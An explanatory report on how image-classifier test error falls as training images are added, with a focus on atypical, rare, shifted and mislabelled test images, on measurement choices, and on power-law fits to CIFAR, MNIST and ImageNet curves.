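# Learning curves for image classifiers on typical and atypical test images

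## What is a learning curve, and which test images count as atypical?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "airplane" or "frog". Most of the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture and combine their responses layer by layer. The network learns from a *training set*, a collection of labeled pictures, rather than from hand-written rules. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

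A large network can memorise its training images, so researchers test it on a separate *test set* that plays no part in training. The classifier's *test error* is the share of test images it gets wrong, so 8% error means 92% accuracy. A *learning curve* shows test error as a function of the number of training images. To draw one, a researcher might train separate networks from scratch on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 images, then measure all of them on the same test set.

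Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the exact definition. Write A for the training procedure, S for a random training set of n images, and err(A(S)) for the chance that the resulting classifier mislabels a new image. Then

E(n) = the average of err(A(S)) over all random training sets S of size n

and the learning curve is E(n) plotted against n. The average is there because any single training set can be a lucky or unlucky draw. Nobody can average over all possible sets, so in practice researchers train on a few draws per size, and the test set stands in for "new images".

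An error rate measured at only one training set size can mislead. A project page from Ai2, a research institute, for a 2021 paper by Derek Hoiem and colleagues shows two real classifiers whose learning curves cross. The classifier that does better when trained on the full training set does worse when images are scarce. Learning curves also help people plan how many images to label. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) fitted curves to the scores of chest X-ray classifiers at small training sizes, and the slope at 50 images correlated strongly with the level at which performance flattened out.

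### The other plot with the same name

During training the algorithm goes over the same images many times, and each full pass is an *epoch*. Many people, especially in the neural network literature, use "learning curve" for the plot of error against epochs. Viering and Loog call that plot a *training curve*, and trace the confusion back at least to 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt used "learning curve" that way in his work on the perceptron, an early neural network. A whole training curve, from first epoch to last, yields one point on a learning curve.

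Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, adds the *scaling law*, which gives error as a function of model size, data and computation together. He also points out that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningless without naming the quantity on the horizontal axis. In this report, that quantity is always the number of training images.

### The datasets

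Four public collections recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Training images | Per class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | about 6,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, objects, scenes | 32×32, colour | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
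| ImageNet (challenge version) | web photographs | varies; often resized to 256×256 | 1,000 | about 1.3 million | over 1,000 | 50,000 |

The CIFAR figures come from Alex Krizhevsky, who built both datasets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a classifier has a tenth as many examples of each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ImageNet competition data was created. The organisers never published the labels of the official test images, so researchers test on the 50,000 validation images instead.

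The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to keep images of objects that were partly hidden or seen from an odd angle, as long as they could still tell what the object was. They were also told to throw out line drawings.

### Four ways for an airplane to be atypical

Loosely, an atypical image is a correctly labelled one that few or no training images resemble. Typicality comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary between typical and atypical. In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) borrow the standard example from psychology, in which a robin is a very typical bird and a penguin or an ostrich is a very atypical one. Images can also be atypical in ways that have little in common, and airplanes can illustrate all of them.

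A test image can be atypical because it belongs to a rare class or group. If a training set holds 5,000 photographs of cars and 50 of airplanes, an ordinary photograph of an airliner is a rare case. A group within a class can also be rare, for instance if only 50 of 5,000 airplane photographs show seaplanes. This kind of atypical image is distinctive because researchers can name the group in advance, count its training images and measure its error separately.

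A test image can be atypical even when its class is common. For example, the training set might have 5,000 airplanes of all the usual kinds, while the test image shows a runway through a cockpit window, with part of the nose in view. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes such a photograph. Software flagged its label, "airplane", as a probable mistake, but the people who checked it found the label correct. Nobody had defined a "cockpit view" group, and there are many other kinds of odd airplane, each with a handful of examples or none. Together they form the *long tail*. Saleh and colleagues give another example, an airplane that people recognised but a network classified as a car with full confidence.

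Some test images come from a shifted source, meaning that the whole test collection differs from the training collection in some systematic way. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be tested on pencil sketches of airplanes, or on photographs from a different kind of camera. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) uses probabilities to distinguish shifted images from the long tail. It reserves "atypical" for images with a small but positive probability of appearing in the source of the training data. It calls shifted images outliers, and they have zero probability of appearing there.

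Whether an atypical test image is rare in the training source or absent from it makes a large difference to its learning curve. If one image in 10,000 from the source is a cockpit view of an airplane, a random training set of 500 images has about a 95% chance of containing none, while one of 50,000 will contain about five. If the source never produces cockpit views, more data from it won't add any, and any improvement on them has to come from what the network learns about airplanes in general.

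Nobody can observe whether a probability is zero or merely tiny, and the answer depends on the dataset. A line drawing of an airplane is a shifted image for CIFAR-10, whose labellers rejected drawings, but is closer to an odd member of the class for ImageNet. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images from scratch and found 410 toys, drawings and other imitations among the 31,448 images that show a single class.

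Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of atypical objects separately from the effect of a change in image source. Saleh and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on two collections from outside ImageNet, one of typical-looking objects and one of atypical ones. AlexNet, a 2012 network, had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet's validation images, 49.5% on the new typical images and 75.0% on the atypical ones. The change of source therefore added about 11 percentage points to the error, and atypicality added about 25 more.

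To make an *adversarial example* from the ordinary airliner, which the classifier gets right, a tester changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes so that the answer becomes "frog". The standard measure is *robust error*. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives the usual definition, which counts an image as an error if any alteration within a size limit ε makes the classifier wrong. Robust error is never lower than ordinary error, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the permitted alterations, and the two are equal at ε = 0. Unlike rare, odd and shifted images, adversarial examples depend on the classifier, so the tester has to search for new ones at every point of the learning curve.

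### Wrong labels and unreadable images

Atypical images, as the term is used here, do not include mislabeled ones. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives an ImageNet example of a warplane labeled "projectile". A classifier that correctly answers "warplane" is marked wrong. Unreadable images are a separate problem. For example, a speck in a 32×32 picture might be an airplane or a bird, and people cannot agree on an answer.

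Northcutt and colleagues counted wrong labels in test sets in 2021. Software used a trained network's predictions to flag test images whose labels seemed implausible. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image, and its label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them endorsed it. By this count, 0.15% of test images had wrong labels in MNIST, 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.85% in CIFAR-100 and 5.83% in ImageNet. Of the 585 images with wrong labels in CIFAR-100, a majority of workers agreed on a different label for 318, and no label won a majority for another 210. In CIFAR-10, images with no majority label (32) outnumbered those where a majority chose a different label (18). Because of those 318 images, a classifier with the right answer for every CIFAR-100 image would still show an error of at least 3.18%. Label errors can therefore make a measured learning curve flatten out well above zero,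 however well the classifier learns.

These counts are too low because people checked only what the software had flagged. Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet in 2026 and put the share of wrong labels at about 12%, twice the earlier figure. They also found that 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Defining atypical images as the ones that classifiers get wrong has two problems: it selects many mislabelled images, and it is circular, since the error on the selected images is high by construction. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 of his supervised classifiers missed and compared them with the new labels. Among those with a firm verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and a further 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for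 which no classifier named a class that was present, which is what most people mean by a "hard" image. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) instead defines the groups from the data, before looking at how any model handles them. Typicality scores fall somewhere between these two approaches, and their merits are discussed with the curves that rely on them.

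### Two ways to state the gap

Once there is an error for typical images and another for atypical ones, the gap between them can be a difference in percentage points or a ratio. The choice can reverse the conclusion. Take these invented numbers:

| | Typical error | Atypical error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training set | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Large training set | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

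In this table, more data either narrows or widens the gap between typical and atypical images, depending on how the gap is measured. Typical error fell fivefold, from 10% to 2%, and atypical error fell threefold, from 30% to 10%, so the ratio of atypical to typical error grew from 3 to 5. But the difference between the two error rates shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. The ratio of typical to atypical accuracy also shrank, from about 1.29 (90% over 70%) to about 1.09 (98% over 90%).

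The difference and the ratio can also move in opposite directions in real measurements. In the experiment by Saleh and colleagues, AlexNet's errors of 49.5% and 75.0% differ by 25.5 points and have a ratio of about 1.5. Under the more lenient top-5 rule, which accepts the right label anywhere among the network's five best guesses, its errors on the same images are 24.0% and 47.1%. The difference falls slightly to 23.1 points, while the ratio rises to almost 2.

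The difference in error rate is probably more useful to someone affected by the classifier's mistakes, because it gives the extra errors per hundred images. The ratio is better suited to the question of which kind of image a network learns faster. It is also what readers see on a logarithmic error axis, which is used for the power-law fits common in this field, because equal ratios appear as equal vertical distances.

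*Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) uses the difference in accuracy between ordinary and shifted images, but warns that a classifier can close this gap by getting worse on ordinary images. *Effective robustness* accounts for this. It is a classifier's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its ordinary test score by a line fitted to standard classifiers.

### Why the average hides the tail

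If a share s of the test images is atypical, the overall error is

E = (1 − s) × E_typical + s × E_atypical

When atypical images make up a share s = 2% of the test set, getting all of them wrong adds only two percentage points to a classifier's overall error. If typical error falls from 10% to 1% as the training set grows while atypical error stays at 100%, overall error falls from 11.8% to about 3%. That looks like a healthy learning curve, but by the end two thirds of the remaining mistakes are on atypical images, where the network has learned nothing.

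ImageNet has a milder version of this. Volkov and colleagues found that the convolutional network EffNetV2 correctly classifies 88.8% of the single-class images in the relabelled validation set, but only 79.0% of the 410 toys and drawings. Removing those 410 images from the test raises overall accuracy by 0.13 percentage points.

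## How are these curves measured with small convolutional networks?

Most of the detailed learning curves come from networks that train in seconds or minutes, because every point on a curve needs its own trained networks. Whether much larger models behave the same way is a separate question.

### What the network computes

A CIFAR-10 picture is a 32×32 grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A *filter* is a small patch of weights, typically 3×3. The network lays the filter over one spot in the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight and adds up the products. The sum is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a bright area next to a dark one. Repeating this at every position gives a map of where the pattern occurs, and a layer with 32 filters produces 32 maps.

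*Pooling* then shrinks the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. This makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. The next layer applies its filters to the pooled maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns over a larger area. After a few rounds, a final classifier multiplies the remaining numbers by a last set of weights to get a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

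Training adjusts the network's weights in *gradient steps*. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of training images, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the mistakes on that batch, and moves them all slightly. The *learning rate* sets how far they move. Most recipes also use *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step and so discourages the network from memorising.

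### The usual testbeds

The standard small network for MNIST is LeNet-5, from 1998, which has two main convolutional layers and about 60,000 weights. In undated working notes, the scientist Michael Nielsen describes training a similar network. It reached 99.1% accuracy with 50,000 training images, 86.5% with 100 (ten of each digit), and 56.9% with ten (one of each).

Many CIFAR-10 studies use a five-layer network, with four convolutional layers and a final classifier. Researchers change its size by changing the number of filters in the first layer, and each later convolutional layer has twice as many as the one before. With 64 filters in the first layer, the network has about 1.56 million weights and passes 90% accuracy when trained on all 50,000 images with *data augmentation*, meaning random shifts and mirror images of the training pictures. *ResNets* are deeper and have shortcuts that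 add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. ResNet-18 has fewer layers than ResNet-20 but far more weights, about 11 million compared with 273,000, because its layers are much wider.

Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, built a network to train quickly, with seven convolutional layers and 1.97 million weights. It averages 94% accuracy after 3.29 seconds of training on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Wider versions trained for longer reach 95% in 10.4 seconds and 96% in 46.3. Others have since cut the time for 94%. Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reports 2.59 seconds for a later version of Jordan's code, 1.98 for one from Hiverge, and 1.828 for a new one by the AI model Claude Fable 5, all on a single A100.

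| Network | Weights | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-style | about 60,000 (LeNet-5) | 50,000 MNIST | 99.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 273,000 | 12,800 CIFAR-10 | 84.8% |
| Five-layer network | 1.56 million | 50,000 CIFAR-10 | over 90% |
| Jordan's fast network | 1.97 million | 50,000 CIFAR-10 | 94.0% |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 50,000 CIFAR-10 | 95.6% |

When Jordan tests the fast network, it classifies six shifted and mirrored copies of each test image and averages the results. Without this step its accuracy drops to 93.2%, so two curves are comparable only if both use the same testing procedure.

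Jordan calculates that confirming a 0.02-percentage-point improvement in accuracy from a change to the recipe takes about 133 runs, because accuracy varies by about 0.14 points from one run to the next. Those runs take 11.1 hours with a five-minute ResNet-18 and 7.3 minutes with the fast network. Research on individual images needs far more runs. Jordan mentions a 2022 project that trained 3 million networks to find out how a network's prediction for a given test image depends on which training images are present. At the 34 seconds per run that Jordan reports, this is about three years of computing on one A100.

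### Drawing the training subsets

The random subsets for different training set sizes can be *nested*, so that the 1,000-image set contains the 500-image set, or drawn independently. *Strategies and Impact of Learning Curve Estimation for CNN-Based Image Classification* (Didyk, Yarish and colleagues, 2023) uses nested subsets. Nesting imitates a collection that grows over time and gives a smoother curve, but the smoothness is partly misleading. An unlucky first 500 images still make up half of the 1,000-image set and a quarter of the 2,000-image set, so the left part of the curve can be too high without looking jagged. With independent draws, a lucky or unlucky subset appears as a bump in the curve. Averaging over several sequences of nested subsets avoids both problems.

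Most studies also balance the classes, for example by taking 50 images of each CIFAR-10 class rather than 500 images at random. This matters most when the training set is small. In a random draw of 100 images from ten equal classes, there is roughly a one in five chance that some class ends up with four images or fewer. Unbalanced draws therefore tend to raise the error on the left of the curve and have little effect on the right, which makes the curve steeper. If the classes are unequal in the source data, however, a balanced subset is not a random sample of it, so the curve doesn't measure exactly how error changes as more data is drawn from that source.

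Balancing classes does not ensure that a subset includes rare kinds of image within a class, such as cockpit views of airplanes, which make up one in 10,000 images. If a researcher draws three random subsets of 5,000 images, there is about a 22% chance that all three will lack cockpit views, and the curve for those views will then come only from networks that never trained on one. Curves for atypical images therefore need more subset draws than curves for average error.

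Repeating a run with different *seeds*, the numbers that set the random starting weights and the order of the images, averages out chance differences in training but not differences between training subsets. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) used three subsets with ten seeds each on most of its datasets. That gives 30 runs, but only three independent draws of the data.

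The fixed test set should not overlap with the training data, but about 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images duplicate training images. A subset of 500 training images contains few of the originals and the full training set contains them all, so the duplicates lower the measured error most at the right end of the curve. The effect on average error is small. Even if a network gets every duplicate right, a true error of 6.2% would be measured as 6.0%. Brigato and colleagues used ciFAIR-10, which replaces the duplicates in the test set with new images.

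### How long to train

Sizes usually go up by doubling, and the training length has to change with them somehow. The two simplest rules are to fix the number of epochs or to fix the number of gradient steps. With batches of 100 images they work out like this:

| Training images | Gradient steps in 100 epochs | Epochs in 50,000 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
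| 50,000 | 50,000 | 100 |

Under the fixed-epoch rule, the network with 500 images gets a hundredth as many steps as the one with the full training set. If 500 steps are too few to fit even the training images, the short training adds to its error and the curve looks too steep. Jordan's recipe is an extreme case. It runs for 9.9 epochs in batches of 1,024, or roughly 480 steps on the full training set. With 1,000 images, which don't fill a single batch, it would take about ten steps.

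If every network trains for the same number of steps and that number is too small, the networks with the most data stop before they have finished learning, and the curve flattens into a floor that longer training would remove. A larger number of steps avoids this, but then every run takes as much compute as the one with the most data. With a fixed number of epochs, if the training set doubles in size from one point to the next, all the smaller runs together take no more compute than the largest.

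In *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, Brigato and Iocchi (2020) cut the number of epochs for training without augmentation from 400 to 50 as their CIFAR-10 subsets grew from 100 to 12,800 images. The number of training steps rose about 16-fold while the training set grew 128-fold. This seems a sensible compromise between fixing the epochs and fixing the steps, though the only real check is whether the training error has stopped falling at every size.

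Their way of recording results is harder to defend. They kept the highest test accuracy each network reached at any point in training. This uses the test labels to decide when to stop, which nobody can do in practice, and it makes every point on the curve look a little better than it should.

### Tuning at each size

The usual training settings for CIFAR-10 come from experience with the full 50,000 images, and they work badly on 500. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with many more filters per layer, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. A common default, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, gave about 46% accuracy. The best combination in their grid search gave about 58%, but it was close to settings at which training failed completely, so a coarse search can easily miss it.

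The 58% is probably a little optimistic, because it is the best of many results on the test images. For their 2022 benchmark, Brigato and colleagues chose the settings without using the test set. They split each small training set about 60 to 40, searched for the settings that did best on the 40%, then retrained on the whole training set and tested once. With 500 CIFAR training images, tuning raised accuracy from 46.5% to 55.2%. Average accuracy over five datasets, including skin lesions, satellite images and medieval handwriting, rose from 57.7% to 70.2%. The best settings combined small batches, learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, and weight decay up to a hundred times the default.

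Tuning the settings for each training set size changes the shape of a curve as well as its height. Suppose that tuned and default settings both reach 5% error on 50,000 images. On 500 images, the default network has 53.5% error and the tuned one 44.8%. The hundredfold increase in data then appears to cut error by a factor of 10.7 with default settings and 9.0 with tuned ones. Using one recipe for every size will therefore overstate how much the extra images helped.

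Tuning the baseline also removed much of the apparent progress in this field. Brigato and colleagues compared the plain tuned network with ten methods designed for small datasets, published between 2017 and 2021. Only Harmonic Networks, which build their filters from preset wave patterns, clearly beat it, averaging 74.0%. The original papers had mostly compared their methods with weak baselines. One reported 37.2% for a plain ResNet-18 on a set of bird photographs, but the same network got 65.8% after tuning.

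This method takes a lot of computing. The search tried 250 settings on each of the three CIFAR subsets, and the final evaluation added 30 runs in total. One point on one curve therefore took 780 runs, although the search stopped many of them early. An eight-point curve would take more than 6,000 runs.

### Does a smaller network do better on little data?

Brigato and Iocchi compared ResNet-20 with three plain networks of four convolutional layers and a final classifier, with 27,000, 102,000 and 398,000 weights. They ran each ten times at eight sizes. These are the CIFAR-10 errors for the smallest and largest plain networks and for ResNet-20, with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, in the plain networks:

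| Training images | Plain, 27,000 weights | Plain, 398,000 weights | ResNet-20 | Plain, 398,000, augmented | ResNet-20, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.3% | 68.1% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 73.4% |
| 800 | 55.1% | 51.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% | 53.1% |
| 3,200 | 46.1% | 40.5% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 12,800 | 37.7% | 30.2% | 28.5% | 22.8% | 15.2% |

Without augmentation, ResNet-20 overtakes the largest plain network only between 6,400 and 12,800 images. With augmentation, the two perform equally well at 1,600 images. Brigato and Iocchi concluded that low-complexity networks can match or beat complex ones when data is scarce.

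But the number of weights can't explain this, because ResNet-20 has fewer weights than the plain network that beats it, and the largest plain network did best at every dataset size in the table. ResNet-20 is deeper and needs more computation per image, so "complex" here has to mean something like depth or computation. It was also trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the defaults that did so badly in the later benchmark. The tuned Wide ResNet in that benchmark has about 11 million weights, and with augmentation it got 44.8% error on 500 images, lower than either augmented network in the table got with 800. Much of the small networks' advantage probably came from settings that happened to suit small datasets.

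Augmentation also helps much more at some training set sizes than at others. Nielsen added copies of the MNIST training digits shifted by one pixel. Error rose slightly with ten digits, from 43.1% to 44.8%, but fell from 13.5% to 7.9% with 100 and from 0.9% to 0.7% with the full 50,000. These are rough figures from a single random subset per size, with little tuning.

### Measuring error on a few hundred test images

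An error rate measured on m independent test images has a standard error, the typical distance from the true value, of about

√(p(1 − p) / m)

where p is the true error rate. At 30% error, 10,000 test images give a standard error of 0.46 percentage points. With 200 images it is 3.2 points, so a measured 30% is compatible with anything from about 24% to 36%. Two hundred is a realistic number. If 2% of the CIFAR-10 test set is atypical, that is all there are. Getting the standard error down to one point would take 2,100 atypical images, and a test set of 105,000 to find them in.

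The same problem affects tuning. Holding out 40% of a 500-image training set leaves 200 images for choosing between settings, so an error rate of 45% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to spot a bad learning rate but not to tell which of two good ones is better.

Training more networks only partly helps. If every network gets the same 60 of the 200 atypical images wrong and the other 140 right, ten networks will all have an error rate of 30%, but the rate on another 200 atypical images could still be 25% or 35%. Averaging over runs reduces only the noise from borderline images, which some networks get right and others wrong. That noise is small on the full CIFAR-10 test set, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points over 10,000 runs of Jordan's fast network.

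The difference between two points on a curve can be measured more precisely than the height of either point, provided both use the same test images. Suppose error on the 200 atypical images falls from 30% to 25% when the training set doubles. If the two networks were tested on separate sets of 200 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. On a shared set, only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong add noise. If those make up 15% of the set, the standard error is about 2.7 points. That is still more than half of the improvement, so doubling the data once will often produce no visible change on atypical images even when the improvement is real. The effect of a hundredfold increase in training data is much easier to see, which is a good reason to spread the training sizes widely.

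Didyk and colleagues found that wide spacing between training sizes also helps predict which of several networks will do best on a full dataset. Among 14 networks tested on photographs of plants, DenseNet169 was the most accurate with 1,800 training images but fifth with 90,000, while ResNet101 rose from third to first. Estimating each network's curve from two small training sizes predicted the final order better when the sizes were far apart, and using four sizes instead of two helped little more.

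## How fast does average test error fall as training images are added?

Researchers usually describe a learning curve with a *power law*, in which error is proportional to the number of training images raised to a negative power:

e(n) = ηn^γ

Here e(n) is the test error, total or per class, of a classifier trained on n images. The scale factor η (eta) sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast the error falls. Taking logarithms gives log e = log η + γ log n, so the curve is a straight line with slope γ when both axes are logarithmic.

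With enough images, this formula gives an error as close to zero as anyone likes. Real classifiers stop short of that, because some test images have wrong labels and because a network of fixed size can only learn so much. The *extended power law* therefore adds a constant:

e(n) = α + ηn^γ

The constant α (alpha) is the asymptotic error, and ηn^γ is the part of the error that more data can remove.

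Theorists have mostly derived learning-curve exponents of −0.5 or −1. The −0.5 comes from the same 1/√n noise that limits measurements on small test sets. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reviewed these derivations and measured the exponents of real networks on text, speech and images. Most were between −0.07 and −0.35, so error fell more slowly than the theory suggested.

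### From one image per class to 800

Hestness and colleagues trained ResNets on random subsets of ImageNet, from one image per class to 800, roughly doubling the size each time. For each subset size, they searched for the network that did best on a fixed set of validation images, trying networks with 10 to 200 layers and 89,000 to 121 million weights. Each point on their curve shows the best network they could find at that size, so the design can differ between points.

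With fewer than about 25 training images per class, the networks did little better than guessing, which gives an error of 99.9% on 1,000 classes. Above that, top-1 error (the ordinary kind) and top-5 error, measured for the same networks on the same pictures, followed power laws with exponents of −0.309 and −0.488. Training on eight times as many images therefore multiplies top-1 error by 0.53 and top-5 error by 0.36. *Cross-entropy loss*, which training minimises and which is large when a network gives the right label a low probability, fell with an exponent of −0.35.

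The threshold of 25 images is not a general rule. Nielsen's small MNIST network did far better than guessing after training on a single example of each digit. Hestness and colleagues also left out weight decay, which helps a great deal on small training sets, so with a better training recipe their models would probably have needed fewer images to beat guessing.

They divide a typical learning curve into three regions: a flat start where error is close to that of random guessing, a straight stretch that follows the power law, and a final floor of irreducible error. They reached the floor only on toy problems. On some curves, error rises for a while as data is added, which fits none of these regions. A later section covers these curves.

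Exponents from the plain and extended formulas are not comparable, even when fitted to the same data. In one set of machine-translation tests, two networks of fixed size followed the extended formula with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, while a plain power law through the best network at each training-set size had an exponent of −0.128. In the extended formula, α accounts for some of the flattening, so γ describes a steeper curve.

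### What an exponent means in images

Multiplying the number of training images by d multiplies average test error by d^γ. When γ = −0.309, doubling the images multiplies error by 2^−0.309, or about 0.81, a 19% reduction. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.309), or about 9.4, times as many images, and reducing it to a quarter takes about 89 times as many. When γ = −0.5, doubling the images reduces error by 29%, halving the error takes 4 times as many images, and reducing it to a quarter takes 16 times as many.

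The gain per added image shrinks even faster when measured in percentage points. A classifier with 40% error at 100,000 training images and an exponent of −0.309 would reach 32.3% error at 200,000 images, 26.1% at 400,000 and 21.0% at 800,000. Over those three doublings, error falls by an average of 7.7, 3.1 and 1.3 points per 100,000 images added.

A floor α makes error fall even more slowly. If a classifier has 10% error and α is 5%, more data can reduce only the other 5 percentage points. With an exponent of −0.5, doubling the data lowers the error to 8.5%, and no finite amount of data will halve the original 10%.

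### Summing up a curve in two numbers

Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, fitted the extended power law to networks trained on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class from CIFAR-100. For each curve they trained 31 networks, from 16 at the smallest size down to one at the largest, with no overlap between training sets of the same size. Most of the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Across 16 kinds of classifier, the fits had an average R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit.

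That figure is weak evidence for the curve, because a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers will pass close to almost any five points that fall steadily. In a more informative test, they left out one size, fitted the curve to the other four, and predicted the error at the missing size. The predictions were off by about 1.04 percentage points on average. Fixing γ at −0.5 increased this to 1.42 points. Adding a fourth adjustable term raised R² to 0.999 but made the predictions worse, with an average miss of 1.30 points.

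The three fitted numbers are individually unstable, because a higher α combined with a steeper exponent gives nearly the same curve over the measured range. Hoiem and colleagues simulated 100 sets of measurements, using the amount of noise they had seen between runs, and refitted the curve to each set. The fitted error at 400 images per class barely moved, while α varied widely. In one of their fits, for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, α is −2.2%, which is impossible for an error rate. When they fixed the exponent γ at −0.5 and used only the three largest training sizes, α became 9.2%, but the fitted error at 400 images per class only rose from 27.7% to 27.8%.

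They therefore recommend reporting two other numbers. The first, e_N, is the fitted error at a chosen size N, usually the full dataset. The second, β_N, is what they call *data-reliance*, and it measures how strongly the error depends on the amount of data near N:

β_N = −2ηγN^γ

It comes from plotting error against 1/√n, where most learning curves are nearly straight, and scaling the slope at N. The two numbers give a simple rule for the error with d times as much data:

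e(dN) ≈ e_N + (1/√d − 1) × β_N

Quadrupling the training data lowers the error by half of β_N, and cutting the data to a quarter raises it by β_N. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with 400 images per class, the error e_N is 27.9% and β_N is 18.2 percentage points. The rule gives an error of 18.8% at 1,600 images per class, close to the 18.3% from the full fitted formula.

Two classifiers with nearly equal error on the full dataset can have very different data-reliance. In an invented example from Hoiem and colleagues, one classifier has 25.3% error and a data-reliance of 4.6, and the other has 25.2% error and a data-reliance of 8.4. By the rule, the first classifier's error would be 3.7 points lower than the second's with a quarter of the data, but 2 points higher with four times the data.

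They also found that data augmentation on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, had about the same effect as training on 1.8 times as many images, at every training set size they tried. If error follows a pure power law, a constant multiplier like this lowers η and leaves γ unchanged, so doubling the data cuts error by the same percentage as it does without augmentation.

### Exponents for small networks

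Several groups have measured exponents on the small datasets. In *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves*, D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025) trained a simple convolutional network and a ResNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, repeating each run up to 30 times with new random subsets. In *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022) trained a network without convolutions on 9 to 120 examples of each MNIST digit. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50, which is not a small network, on photographs of nine crops and weeds. The last column shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error if the error has no floor.

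| Source | Network | Dataset | Training images | Exponent | Data to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amico and colleagues | simple convolutional | MNIST | 89–48,000 | −0.55 | 3.5× |
| D'Amico and colleagues | simple convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 4,000–48,000 | −0.25 | 16× |
| D'Amico and colleagues | simple convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 4,000–48,000 | −0.16 | 76× |
| D'Amico and colleagues | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 6,000–46,000 | −0.56 | 3.4× |
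| D'Amico and colleagues | ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 6,000–46,000 | −0.37 | 6.5× |
| Meir and colleagues | fully connected | MNIST | 90–1,200 | −0.50 | 4× |
| Beck and colleagues | ResNet-50 | plants | 900–9,000 | −0.62 | 3.1× |
| Hestness and colleagues | best ResNet at each size | ImageNet | about 25,000–800,000 | −0.309 | 9.4× |

When the exponent is small, a small change in it greatly changes the last column. D'Amico and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.07 in the exponent for the simple network on CIFAR-10. Within that uncertainty, halving the error could take from 9 times the data (an exponent of −0.32) to 47 times (−0.18).

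The exponent depends on the dataset. With the same simple network, it is −0.55 on digits and −0.16 on 100 kinds of object. Hestness and colleagues concluded that the choice of network hardly affects the exponent, and that better designs lower the curve without making it steeper. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, trained 19 architectures on five datasets, with the labels merged into two classes. They similarly found that the exponents clustered by dataset, with smaller differences between architectures. Their fully connected network was an exception on MNIST and on a similar set of Japanese characters.

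Architecture has a much larger effect in the table, where the ResNet's exponent on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the size of the simple network's. Brigato and Iocchi's measurements on CIFAR-10 agree, implying exponents of about −0.26 for the largest plain network and −0.45 for ResNet-20 between 800 and 12,800 images with augmentation. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Hestness and colleagues let the network grow with the data, while the simple networks have a fixed size and may run short of capacity, which flattens the curve at larger training sizes. With small networks, it is safer to assume that the exponent depends on both the data and the network.

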